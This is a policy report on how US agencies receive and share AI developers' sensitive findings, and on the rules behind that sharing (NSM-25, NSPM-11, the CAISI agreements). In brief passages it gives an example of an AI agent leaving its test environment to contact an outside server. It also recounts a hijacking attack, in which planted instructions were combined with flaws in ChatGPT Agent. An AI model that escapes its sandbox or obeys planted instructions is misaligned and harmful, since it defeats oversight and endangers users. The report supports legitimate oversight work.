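# Which US agencies receive AI developers' sensitive findings, and who may see them

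## Background: what developers share and who is in the chain

Companies that build advanced AI models in the United States tell the federal government some of what they learn about the dangers of those models. They disclose how well a model performs tasks relevant to hacking or weapons, where its safeguards fail, and what flaws it has found in other people's software. Sometimes they let government testers use a model before its public release. Their main point of contact is a small body in the Department of Commerce, called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026 and "the institute" in this report. The institute's staff cannot judge every finding alone. For example, checking a model's answer about a nuclear weapon requires someone who knows how nuclear weapons work, and most such people work for the Department of Energy or its laboratories.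 Some findings therefore also go to energy, defense, homeland security, intelligence and health agencies.

A sensitive finding is information from an AI developer that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. Somebody in government or industry usually has to act on it, by patching the software or preparing for the hazard, but each additional reader adds another way for it to leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

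### Five kinds of sensitive finding

1. Capability test results, which show what a model can do at a task with dangerous uses. A developer might find that untrained volunteers finish a harmless practice experiment twice as often with the model's help as with a search engine. Testers call that difference "uplift", and NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft guide to measuring it.
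2. Safeguard failures. Safeguards are whatever keeps a model from giving dangerous help, such as trained refusals and filters on its output. A tester might notice that a model refuses a question in English and answers the same question in a rarer language.
3. Software vulnerabilities that a model has found. A model might discover that a malformed image file crashes a popular photo viewer, weeks before the viewer's maker has a fix ready.
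4. Access to unreleased or unsafeguarded models. A developer might give government testers accounts on a model a month before launch, with its refusals switched off so that they can measure what it is able to do.
5. Incident reports. A developer might report that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) left its test environment and contacted an outside server.

The term "incident" is broad. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, applies it both to cyberattacks on AI systems and to harm from their misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. An incident report can therefore cover a stolen password at an AI company or a misbehaving AI agent, though quite different officials would want to read about each.

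Findings also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A vulnerability is most dangerous between its discovery and the day users install the patch, and the same is true of a safeguard failure that the developer can repair. A capability result has no comparable point at which it becomes less sensitive. Developers often publish the headline score, but the questions, the model's full answers, and the method used to elicit them are usually worth protecting. When a developer gives the government access to a model instead of a result, the government's testers produce their own results and may learn something the developer does not know.

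### Whether developers have to share

Federal arrangements for AI developers to share sensitive findings have nearly all been voluntary, under presidents of both parties. The one significant exception lasted less than fifteen months.

That exception was Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. A company had to report its training plans, its protections for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and its results from red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw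 out dangerous behavior. Those results included whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain and whether it could find and exploit software flaws. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers some of the same ground but does not compel developers to take part. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the order asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine certain models before other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies, receive them. It does not require a license or advance approval. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not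 explained how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In October three agencies published ten practices, including reporting, for handling incidents with rogue AI agents. These are also voluntary, according to Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

The obvious weakness of a voluntary arrangement is that a developer can decline. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) adds that officials may define the covered models too narrowly and that the review period may be too short to find the problem. It also mentions a case that was not voluntary, in which the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. An order to stop offering a model is different from a standing duty to report on one, though.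 Developers who saw this happen might share more to stay on good terms with the government, or they might share less. CRS leaves the effect on companies' cooperation for Congress to consider.

### The institute and its three names

The Commerce Department announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, days after Biden signed his order. It placed AISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is best known for measurement science and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and companies are used to working with it on voluntary standards.

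In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the body as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. In a presentation that month, NIST (2025) stated that CAISI would continue to operate within NIST and would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems.

The institute's third name came with a government-wide change of terminology. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, as the official federal term, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the change the same day. By the next afternoon, NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term as its title. There is no date on NIST's page about the institute for when CAISI became CAISSI. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to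 move to White House* (2026) used the name "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" on October 12, so the change very probably happened in the two weeks between the order and that report.

In federal documents since that autumn, "SI" means AI, while developers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December. An AISI agreement from 2024, a CAISI model assessment from summer 2026 and a CAISSI draft guide all come from the same body.

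According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute now makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including whether they contain hidden backdoors. Some of this work does not require anyone to share sensitive findings. For example, CAISI assessed the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, whose weights the public can download.

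The office is small for this much work. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The institute is still formally part of the Commerce Department, but the two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press also described a new, informal line of reporting to the White House.

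### Classified, controlled and unclassified

The word "unclassified" in the institute's job description affects where a finding can go. Federal information is broadly either classified or unclassified, and some unclassified information has its own handling rules.

Information is classified when an authorized official determines that its unauthorized release could damage national security. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, in rising order of expected damage. An official can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. A developer's discovery is therefore not classified just because it is dangerous, and it is ordinarily the company's private, unclassified information when it reaches the institute. The conclusions that government testers draw from it may be classified. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because Congress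 made it secret by statute, under the name Restricted Data.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. Trade secrets that a company submits in confidence are a typical example. Officials don't need a security clearance to read CUI, but they need a lawful government purpose, and they are not allowed to post it on a website. The government's other unclassified information has no such controls, though agencies don't necessarily publish it.

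The same commercial model can undergo both unclassified and classified testing. The institute leads unclassified evaluations, while Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified process, led by the National Security Agency, to measure a model's cyber capabilities. The test, and perhaps the score, is classified even though customers will be able to buy the model.

To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a need to know. A clearance is a judgment, made after a background investigation, that a person can be trusted with classified information up to a certain level. Need-to-know is a separate determination that the person requires particular information for an authorized government task. Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a web browser, and the government classifies its own analysis of the flaw. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance who works on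 military radar should not see the analysis, because the engineer has no need to know. A colleague whose job is to protect the affected computers may well have both the clearance and the need to know.

### The agencies that recur

Six departments and offices besides Commerce appear again and again.

| Department or office | Body to know | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense runs the armed forces. The NSA, inside it, collects foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. |
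| Energy | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | The NNSA maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Energy also owns the national laboratories, most of which contractors run. |
| Homeland Security | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | CISA defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and other critical services. |
| Director of National Intelligence | The director's own office | The director coordinates the intelligence agencies. |
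| Health and Human Services | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | The NIH conducts and funds biomedical research. |
| Treasury | The department itself | Treasury looks after federal finances and the financial system, and since June 2026 has led work on a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities. |

The NSA belongs in two of these rows because it is both part of the Defense Department and an intelligence agency. In October 2026, Trump gave the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, the additional role of AI czar, Reuters reported. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

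Names have also changed at the Defense Department. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025, and on November 13, 2026, it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The announcement included an assurance that existing programs and partnerships would continue (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, evidently its AI Security Center under a new name, joined CAISSI and CISA in issuing the October incident guidance (NSA, 2026).

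Most of these agencies joined the arrangement early. When the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on testing AI for national security risks, in November 2024, its first members came from Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and the NIH. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists participants from ten national laboratories under Energy alone, and a later update puts the membership at more than ten agencies as of May 2026. Treasury was not a founding member, and NIST does not name it among the institute's partner agencies on the CAISI page, though that list is open-ended. Executive Order 14409 gave Treasury its role, which concerns software vulnerabilities and the security of advanced models. Treasury has no comparable role in biology or nuclear weapons.

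## Which agency leads for which hazard

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed in October 2024, was the clearest public statement of which agency tested AI models for which hazard, but Trump rescinded it on June 5, 2026. Under the memorandum, Commerce led most unclassified testing, Energy led on nuclear risk, and the NSA was to build classified tests for cyber. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, put the NSA in charge of a classified cyber process, but no published presidential order appears to have reassigned the other hazards.

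NSM-25 is still worth reviewing because the institute's current role is close to the one in the memorandum. The memorandum also had rules that have no equivalent in the later public documents, such as how quickly test results had to be passed on and who would tell the developer.

### The division of labor in 2024

The assignments are in section 3.3 of the memorandum, which is available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies. That section made AISI, as the institute was then called, the government's primary point of contact for AI developers. AISI was to build a lasting ability to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of the most advanced models before their release. The tests were to cover risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", meaning roughly what a model can do without a person directing it. Where appropriate, they were also to cover privacy,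 discrimination and freedom of expression. Nuclear risk went to the Department of Energy.

Other agencies were to run classified tests in their own fields alongside the unclassified ones. The two kinds of test can measure different things about the same model. An unclassified cyber test might use practice flaws that any security researcher could look up, while a classified one might use techniques that the NSA knows from its own operations and would not show to a company.

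| Hazard | Unclassified lead | Classified lead | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | AISI | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Results to AISI within 30 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy | Energy, mainly through the NNSA | Results to AISI within 30 days, and a yearly assessment to the President |
| Biological and chemical | AISI | No single lead. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI were to plan the tests together | Results to AISI within 30 days, from any agency that ran or paid for tests |
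| Autonomy | AISI | None named | Results to AISI within 30 days, from any agency that ran or paid for tests |

AISI had to write its own yearly report for the President, summarizing the findings of every assessment it had conducted or received. It also had to state whether each problem needed fixing and whether the fixes had worked.

Most of these jobs came with deadlines, counted from the signing on October 24, 2024:

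- By February 21, 2025 (120 days), the NSA was to be able to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could find or worsen cyber threats. Energy was to "seek to develop" the same for nuclear and radiological risks, a slightly softer instruction.
- By April 22 (180 days), AISI was to have tried to test at least two advanced models before release, if companies cooperated, and to have issued guidance for developers on measuring dangerous capabilities. Energy was to have finished its first nuclear evaluation of a model.
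- By May 22 (210 days), Energy, Homeland Security and AISI were to have a roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests.
- By July 21 (270 days), the first yearly reports were due, and Energy was to have a pilot project with facilities for the classified biological and chemical tests.

All of these dates fell after Biden left office. On the first day of his new term, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for section 3.3, but he left NSM-25 in place for more than sixteen months before replacing it. The agencies therefore worked under Trump for nearly all of the time Biden's memorandum was in force.

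The cyber and nuclear assignments were the firmest. For nuclear risk, the Energy Department had to build infrastructure for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also had to work out the legal and technical means of moving companies' models into that infrastructure quickly and securely. It was to test models as it received them and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (further training) that might make them more capable. Testing fine-tuned models matters because someone who steals a model's weights could fine-tune it too.

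The biological and chemical assignment was much weaker because it covered only planning classified tests, not running them. Homeland Security was to supply information about threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible and help interpret the results. The roadmap also had to deal with the risk that a secret government project to find out whether AI can help make a biological weapon may look to other countries like a biological weapons project. Section 3.3 also lists Health and Human Services, but for work on biosafety tools and publishing standards, not for testing models.

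#### The 30-day rule

Any agency that conducted or funded safety testing of AI systems had to share the results with AISI within 30 days of finishing. Agencies still had to respect the protections for classified and controlled information, so a Top Secret result from the NSA might have reached only a few people at AISI, while their colleagues received a summary or nothing.

For nuclear findings, the Department of Energy had to complete its initial evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving the model, and the result was due at AISI within 30 days after that. If the NNSA had received a model on May 1, 2025, it could have finished testing on May 31 and reported on June 30 without missing a deadline. If the company had launched the model in mid-June, AISI might not yet have known the result.

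Section 3.3 was looser about sending findings from AISI to specialist agencies than about bringing them into the institute. AISI had to share findings from its first round of tests with the president's national security adviser, the developer, and other agencies "as appropriate". It had no fixed deadline for sending a cyber result to the NSA or a biological one to Homeland Security.

#### Who told the developer

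If AISI or another agency, such as the NSA or Energy, determined that a model's capabilities could significantly harm public safety, AISI was to be the primary point of contact for giving the developer the finding and any advice on reducing the risk. The developer would then deal with one office, which would already know about the company's agreements and past tests. The arrangement also put an extra step between the people who best understood a finding and the people who could fix the problem. The word "primary" left room for an NNSA scientist to speak to the company directly, but section 3.3 did not explain when that would be allowed.

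None of this applied to an agency testing a model to decide whether to buy it. The Defense Department could evaluate a chatbot for its own use without going through AISI, and section 3.3 explicitly kept AISI out of judging whether AI systems were suitable for national security work. The distinction between testing a model for danger to the public and testing it for the government's own use is important for understanding the document that came next.

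### What NSPM-11 put in its place

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mainly about the second kind of testing. It covers how military, intelligence and other national security agencies can adopt AI faster and rely on it safely. Section 3(f), a single sentence, rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

There is no list of the associated guidance. The obvious candidate is the framework for agencies' own use of AI that accompanied NSM-25, since the 2024 text calls that framework "associated". The phrase "associated guidance" could also cover the testing guidance that AISI was to write for developers. Even then, the effect may be small, because NIST has published voluntary technical guidance for decades and does not need a national security memorandum to do so.

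The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet on the day of the signing, saying that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint is about checking whether a model can help build a bomb, although the first may have been aimed partly at provisions like the one on discrimination in section 3.3. Critics also focused mostly on other issues. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC said the memorandum paid "lip service" to civil liberties. Judging by the public argument, the hazard assignments seem to have been dropped with the rest of NSM-25, without anyone making a case against them.

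Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 orders Defense, Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with willing companies to help protect advanced AI from theft and "malicious distillation" (training a copy of a model on the original's answers). The partners may exchange threat intelligence, vet staff, secure data centers and run joint red-team exercises. A red-team exercise could easily turn up a safeguard failure, and the NSA would then have a sensitive finding that had never passed through Commerce. The agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable".

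Section 5(f) orders the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI for national security. The wording is broad enough to include tests for dangerous capabilities, but its examples, such as keeping high-security systems in working order, are about AI that the government runs. The section names no hazards, so it does not assign a lead agency for chemical weapons or any other hazard.

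Section 3(b) could affect testing indirectly. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but agencies may grant waivers of up to a year, including for testing arrangements and sharing threat intelligence. A developer could therefore lose its government business and still have its models tested.

The memorandum's fifteen addressees include Treasury but not Commerce or Health and Human Services. Those two departments may still be covered, because NSPM-11 defines the "national security enterprise" to include any agency that serves "a national security role", and the institute arguably does. But the public text gives neither department a task.

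#### The documents due in autumn 2026

Some of the missing assignments may be in a classified annex, which was due by September 3, 2026. October 3 was the deadline for the testing methods and for a joint strategy on managing AI risks, with baseline security practices for national security agencies.

Public sources don't establish whether officials finished any of these. Most coverage of NSPM-11 is from June, and the scarcity of later coverage is weak evidence either way. Officials can issue a classified annex without announcing it. The testing methods go first to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, and are to be published only "where appropriate". The strategy must pass four reviewers, but section 5(e) anticipates its publication, so it is the most likely of the three to be published.

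NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" in its list of terms but never uses the phrase again. The definition may be left over from an earlier draft, or the annex may contain instructions on incidents.

### The authority that remains

The institute's role also has a basis outside NSM-25. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (June 3, 2025) gave CAISI its lead on unclassified evaluations a year before Trump rescinded the memorandum. The statement names cyber, biological and chemical risks. It does not mention autonomy, discrimination or privacy, though the words "such as" leave room for autonomy. CAISI was to develop methods and conduct evaluations with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the White House science office. The statement does not name Health and Human Services.

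As Commerce Secretary, Lutnick could give instructions to Commerce, but he had no power to make the NSA or the Department of Energy send their results to CAISI within 30 days. The statement only describes coordination, and the other agencies can coordinate as much or as little as they like.

The second source is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* entry lists evaluations, national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities. The plan recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and other agencies that have relevant expertise. It also recommends that CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions build and update the necessary tests. The plan is closer to a government-wide assignment than the Lutnick statement, because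 it comes from the White House and covers chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks together. But it calls these "recommended policy actions", sets no deadlines for sharing results and doesn't specify who tells the developer.

A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the statutes that give agencies their authority, and Section 7(a) of NSPM-11 includes the usual assurance that it does not impair that authority. The Department of Energy keeps its responsibility for nuclear weapons information under the Atomic Energy Act. CISA can still help the operators of power and water systems, and Health and Human Services can still regulate laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. These laws mostly predate advanced AI, and they establish what each agency is for but not which of two interested agencies should test a model first.

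The institute has the weakest legal position of the group. NIST has statutory authority to work on AI standards, but Insurance Journal (2026) reported in May that Congress had not written the institute itself into law. A bill then before the House would do so. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a June 22 draft, a renamed center inside NIST would make voluntary agreements with developers for "classified or unclassified evaluations" covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. That remit would be wider than AISI's in 2024, when Energy handled nuclear risk and the NSA handled classified cyber tests. The center's director would have to consult Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The draft would authorize $20 million a year, twice the institute's present allocation. It would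 give the center no power to regulate and would expire after five years.

Set against the assignments of 2024, the public replacements look like this:

| Assignment in NSM-25 | Public replacement |
|---|---|
| The institute is developers' main contact | Commerce statement, June 2025 |
| The institute leads unclassified cyber, biological and chemical tests | Commerce statement, June 2025, and the AI Action Plan |
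| The institute tests for autonomy | None by name |
| The NSA runs classified cyber tests | Executive Order 14409 |
| Energy leads on nuclear risk | None, though Energy's statutes still apply |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute plan classified biological and chemical tests | None |
| Agencies send results to the institute within 30 days | None |
| The institute tells a developer about another agency's dangerous finding | None this specific |
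| The institute and Energy report to the President every year | None |

### Whether the old division survives

An official could conclude from this record that the agencies still divide the work roughly as they did in 2024, because they have the same expertise and habits. The official could also conclude that the division has lapsed for every hazard except cyber, the only one for which Trump signed a new order.

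There is decent evidence that the institute's role continued after NSM-25 was rescinded. In late November 2026, NIST still described that role in nearly the words of the Lutnick statement, with "SI" in place of "AI" and the same list of partner agencies. The institute also completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the rescission, since that model came out on June 16. The October incident guidance is better evidence of cooperation between agencies, because CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's center issued it jointly, four months after the rescission.

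Much of the other evidence predates Trump's rescission of NSM-25. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and NIST's count of more than ten agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce dates from the same month. Both show that the arrangement was active a month before the rescission, but not that it continued afterward.

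The argument for a lapse starts with the words "rescinds and replaces" in section 3(f), since it is hard to argue that a duty continues after its only source has been withdrawn. The timing adds some support. Trump signed the cyber order and NSPM-11 within three days of each other, so officials were evidently able to write a new assignment when they wanted one, but they published nothing similar for biology, chemistry or nuclear risk.

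Each reading is right about a different part of NSM-25, which gave agencies jobs and set obligations between them. The jobs largely have a basis outside the memorandum, but the obligations (the 30 days, the yearly reports, the roadmap) depended on it alone and have very probably lapsed unless the annex restores them. If the NNSA finished testing a model today, its scientists could send the result to CAISI, and might well do so through contacts they have had since 2024, but no public rule would require them to or set a deadline.

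Energy's lead on nuclear risk is the safest to rely on, since no other civilian department has the people or the legal authority to do the work. The institute's lead on unclassified biological and chemical testing is also fairly secure, as long as the Commerce Secretary and the White House want it. The main gap is classified biological and chemical testing, which had no lead agency in 2024, and the plan for choosing how to proceed has lost its mandate. An agency may be doing this work under its own authority, but a developer with a worrying biological result could not find out which one from any published order.

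Even the institute's position as first contact is less certain than its web page suggests. In August the administration agreed a voluntary framework with leading companies for reviewing models before release, under the June cyber order. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a mix of administration officials would run the reviews, with no single agency in charge. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had defined neither term clearly. If "national security risks" includes biological weapons, the framework may have created a second route for biological findings that the institute does not lead. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*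 reported that the administration had still not published the text.

Some members of Congress object to this on principle. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told reporters that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Clayton's Super Intelligence Force also does outreach to AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so a developer with a finding that doesn't clearly fall under one hazard could now reasonably call Commerce, the NSA or Clayton's office.

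## The handover from the institute to other agencies

Two arrangements connect the institute to specialists in other agencies. Its agreements with AI developers set the terms on which it receives models and information, and the TRAINS Taskforce gives it a regular group of officials and scientists to consult. NIST has announced and outlined both, but neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the text of any agreement, and the taskforce has no public charter. So while people from other agencies fairly clearly take part in the institute's work, it is much less clear what information they may take back to their own offices.

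### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

AISI announced its first agreements with developers on August 29, 2024, one with Anthropic and one with OpenAI. Both were memoranda of understanding, which set out how the parties intend to work together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding, so a company that stopped supplying models would probably not have broken a contract.

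According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, AISI would get access to major new models before and after their release, and would work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart, the only other government body with a part in this plan. NIST did not mention the NSA, the Energy Department or any other American agency that might want the results.

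That omission is weak evidence about what the agreements contain, because press releases leave a lot out. AISI also set up the TRAINS taskforce less than three months later, which suggests that it expected to be able to share something with other agencies. But the taskforce's members could have helped design tests without seeing any company's results.

According to NIST's March 2026 slides for its advisory committee (NIST, 2026), the memoranda gave the institute privileged access to models and involved "confidential sharing of evaluation results" to improve safeguards and develop evaluation methods. Developers also waived their terms of service so that the institute could jailbreak models (get past their safeguards) and look for security problems.

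The slide does not specify who shares the results with whom. Presumably the institute and the developer share them with each other, because the developer is the one who can improve the safeguards. Warning the NSA that hackers will soon have a better tool would be a different purpose, which the slide neither mentions nor rules out.

The waiver could also matter to other agencies. A government chemist who tries to jailbreak a commercial model from an ordinary account is probably breaking the company's rules and may lose the account. The chemist would be better off working under the institute's waiver if it covers visitors, but no public document settles whether it does.

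The number of memoranda is uncertain. The slide lists "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA". GSA is the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. If NIST meant three developers, one had apparently signed a memorandum that the institute had not announced.

The institute has separate research and data agreements with outside organizations, including RAND, METR, SecureBio, Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University. These give it access to private benchmarks and proprietary data, and let it share benchmarks it has improved. The slide does not list developers' models or test results among what these partners receive. On the public evidence, the outside organizations mostly help to develop the tests, and there is no sign that they routinely see the results.

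#### A finding that went straight back to the developer

The best-documented finding under these agreements concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI studied the product before its release and attacked it afterward. CAISI's testers found two new vulnerabilities. Under some circumstances, an attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

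The testers first thought that OpenAI's other defenses made the flaws useless. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions that the agent mistakes for legitimate ones. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI immediately reported the problem to OpenAI, which fixed it within one business day.

OpenAI mentions no other American agency in its account, and perhaps no others needed to know. The repair took one day, so telling more people would have added risk for little benefit. If it had taken months, CISA would have had good reason to warn federal offices that used the product.

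Capability results are a better test of whether findings reach other agencies, because a developer usually can't remove a model's knowledge of chemistry in a day. By September 2025, OpenAI and CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating models in cyber, chemical-biological and other national security fields. OpenAI did not name any agency that received the results. NIST (2025) issued a statement that month about security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and credited the UK AI Security Institute as CAISI's partner in that work.

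### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) linked the agreements to a pledge the administration made in July 2025 and to officials' growing alarm at the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. News reports differ on which ones. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* described a renegotiated deal with those three companies, while MeriTalk said the earlier agreements were with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk is very probably right, because NIST referred to partnerships it had already announced.

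NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is much more useful on handover than the 2024 announcement. By the time it was published, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of state-of-the-art models that had not been released. The total seems to include models that were already on sale, and NIST did not break it down by company or hazard, or disclose how many of the results other agencies saw.

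Developers "frequently" gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. OpenAI has described what such access involved in its work with the British institute. It gave the British testers "helpful-only" versions of models with certain guardrails removed, and switched off the system that would normally have banned their accounts. The testers could also read the reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor for misuse. NIST has not published anything as detailed about CAISI's access.

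Passing on an unsafeguarded model is more dangerous than passing on a test score showing that the model is good at chemistry, because anyone with access to the model can ask it anything. NIST did not specify whether CAISI's testers use such models on the companies' servers or hold copies of the weights, which would be the most valuable thing to steal.

NIST says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Nextgov/FCW reported that the models "will be tested" there, but NIST's wording shows only that the agreements allow it. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so someone would have to put a copy of the model on a classified system, which might well belong to Defense or Energy. If so, the institute would be arranging for another agency to host the model, a much bigger handover than sending a report. NIST has not disclosed whether this has happened.

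For other agencies, the most important part of NIST's announcement about the agreements is that evaluators from across government "may participate in evaluations" and regularly give feedback through TRAINS. NIST is unlikely to have written this if the agreements forbade it, so the developers have presumably accepted that some people outside Commerce will see their models. The word "may" leaves open how often these evaluators take part.

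NIST also aimed for "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities". That requires sharing some conclusions outside the Commerce Department, although a short briefing for a few senior officials would be enough.

#### The page that disappeared

Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its page about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that on Monday, May 11, the link led to an error message. The link later redirected to CAISI's website. The department, the White House and the three companies did not immediately respond to questions about the deletion, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

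The Next Web expected readers to take the deletion as evidence of disagreement inside the government. It also reported that several federal officials had publicly questioned early access to models, because foreign spies might target whatever the government held. The timing gives some support to the idea of disagreement. Nextgov/FCW confirmed on the day of the announcement that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release, and some officials may not have wanted to advertise an arrangement that the order might change. But the department may just have been removing a duplicate, which would fit the redirect equally well.

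The deletion is poor evidence that the agreements ended, as The Next Web also pointed out. NIST's website has an announcement dated May 5 with the details above. NIST's careers page for the institute, which uses the institute's autumn 2026 name, still describes voluntary partnerships in which leading companies support the evaluation of their most capable models before deployment.

### What the unpublished text would settle

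NIST's publications about the agreements don't include a rule on passing results on. An agreement might allow the institute to send results to any federal agency that has a use for them. It might instead require the developer's permission each time, or let officials read results at the institute's offices without keeping copies. The May announcement is consistent with any of these arrangements, and the five developers may have accepted different terms.

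Developers have reason to care about the difference, since some possible recipients are their customers and others can take action against them. One possible recipient that can take action is inside the Commerce Department. On June 12, 2026, the department cited its export-control powers and ordered Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. It lifted all the controls on June 30. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), a set of requests from a government-accountability nonprofit, describes these events.

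The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is in the same department as NIST but separate from it, handles export controls. There is no public evidence that the bureau used the institute's test results to reach its decision. But a developer would want to know whether its agreement prevents NIST from passing results to the bureau, which can take the developer's product off the market. If the agreement restricts sharing only with "other agencies", for example, lawyers could argue about whether the bureau is one.

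Even if the government had granted Protect Democracy's requests in full, the records would not have answered this question. The organization asked for the text of the later voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, its legal basis, and which companies were taking part. It also asked about the new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It sent its Commerce Department request to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and did not ask for the institute's agreements with developers.

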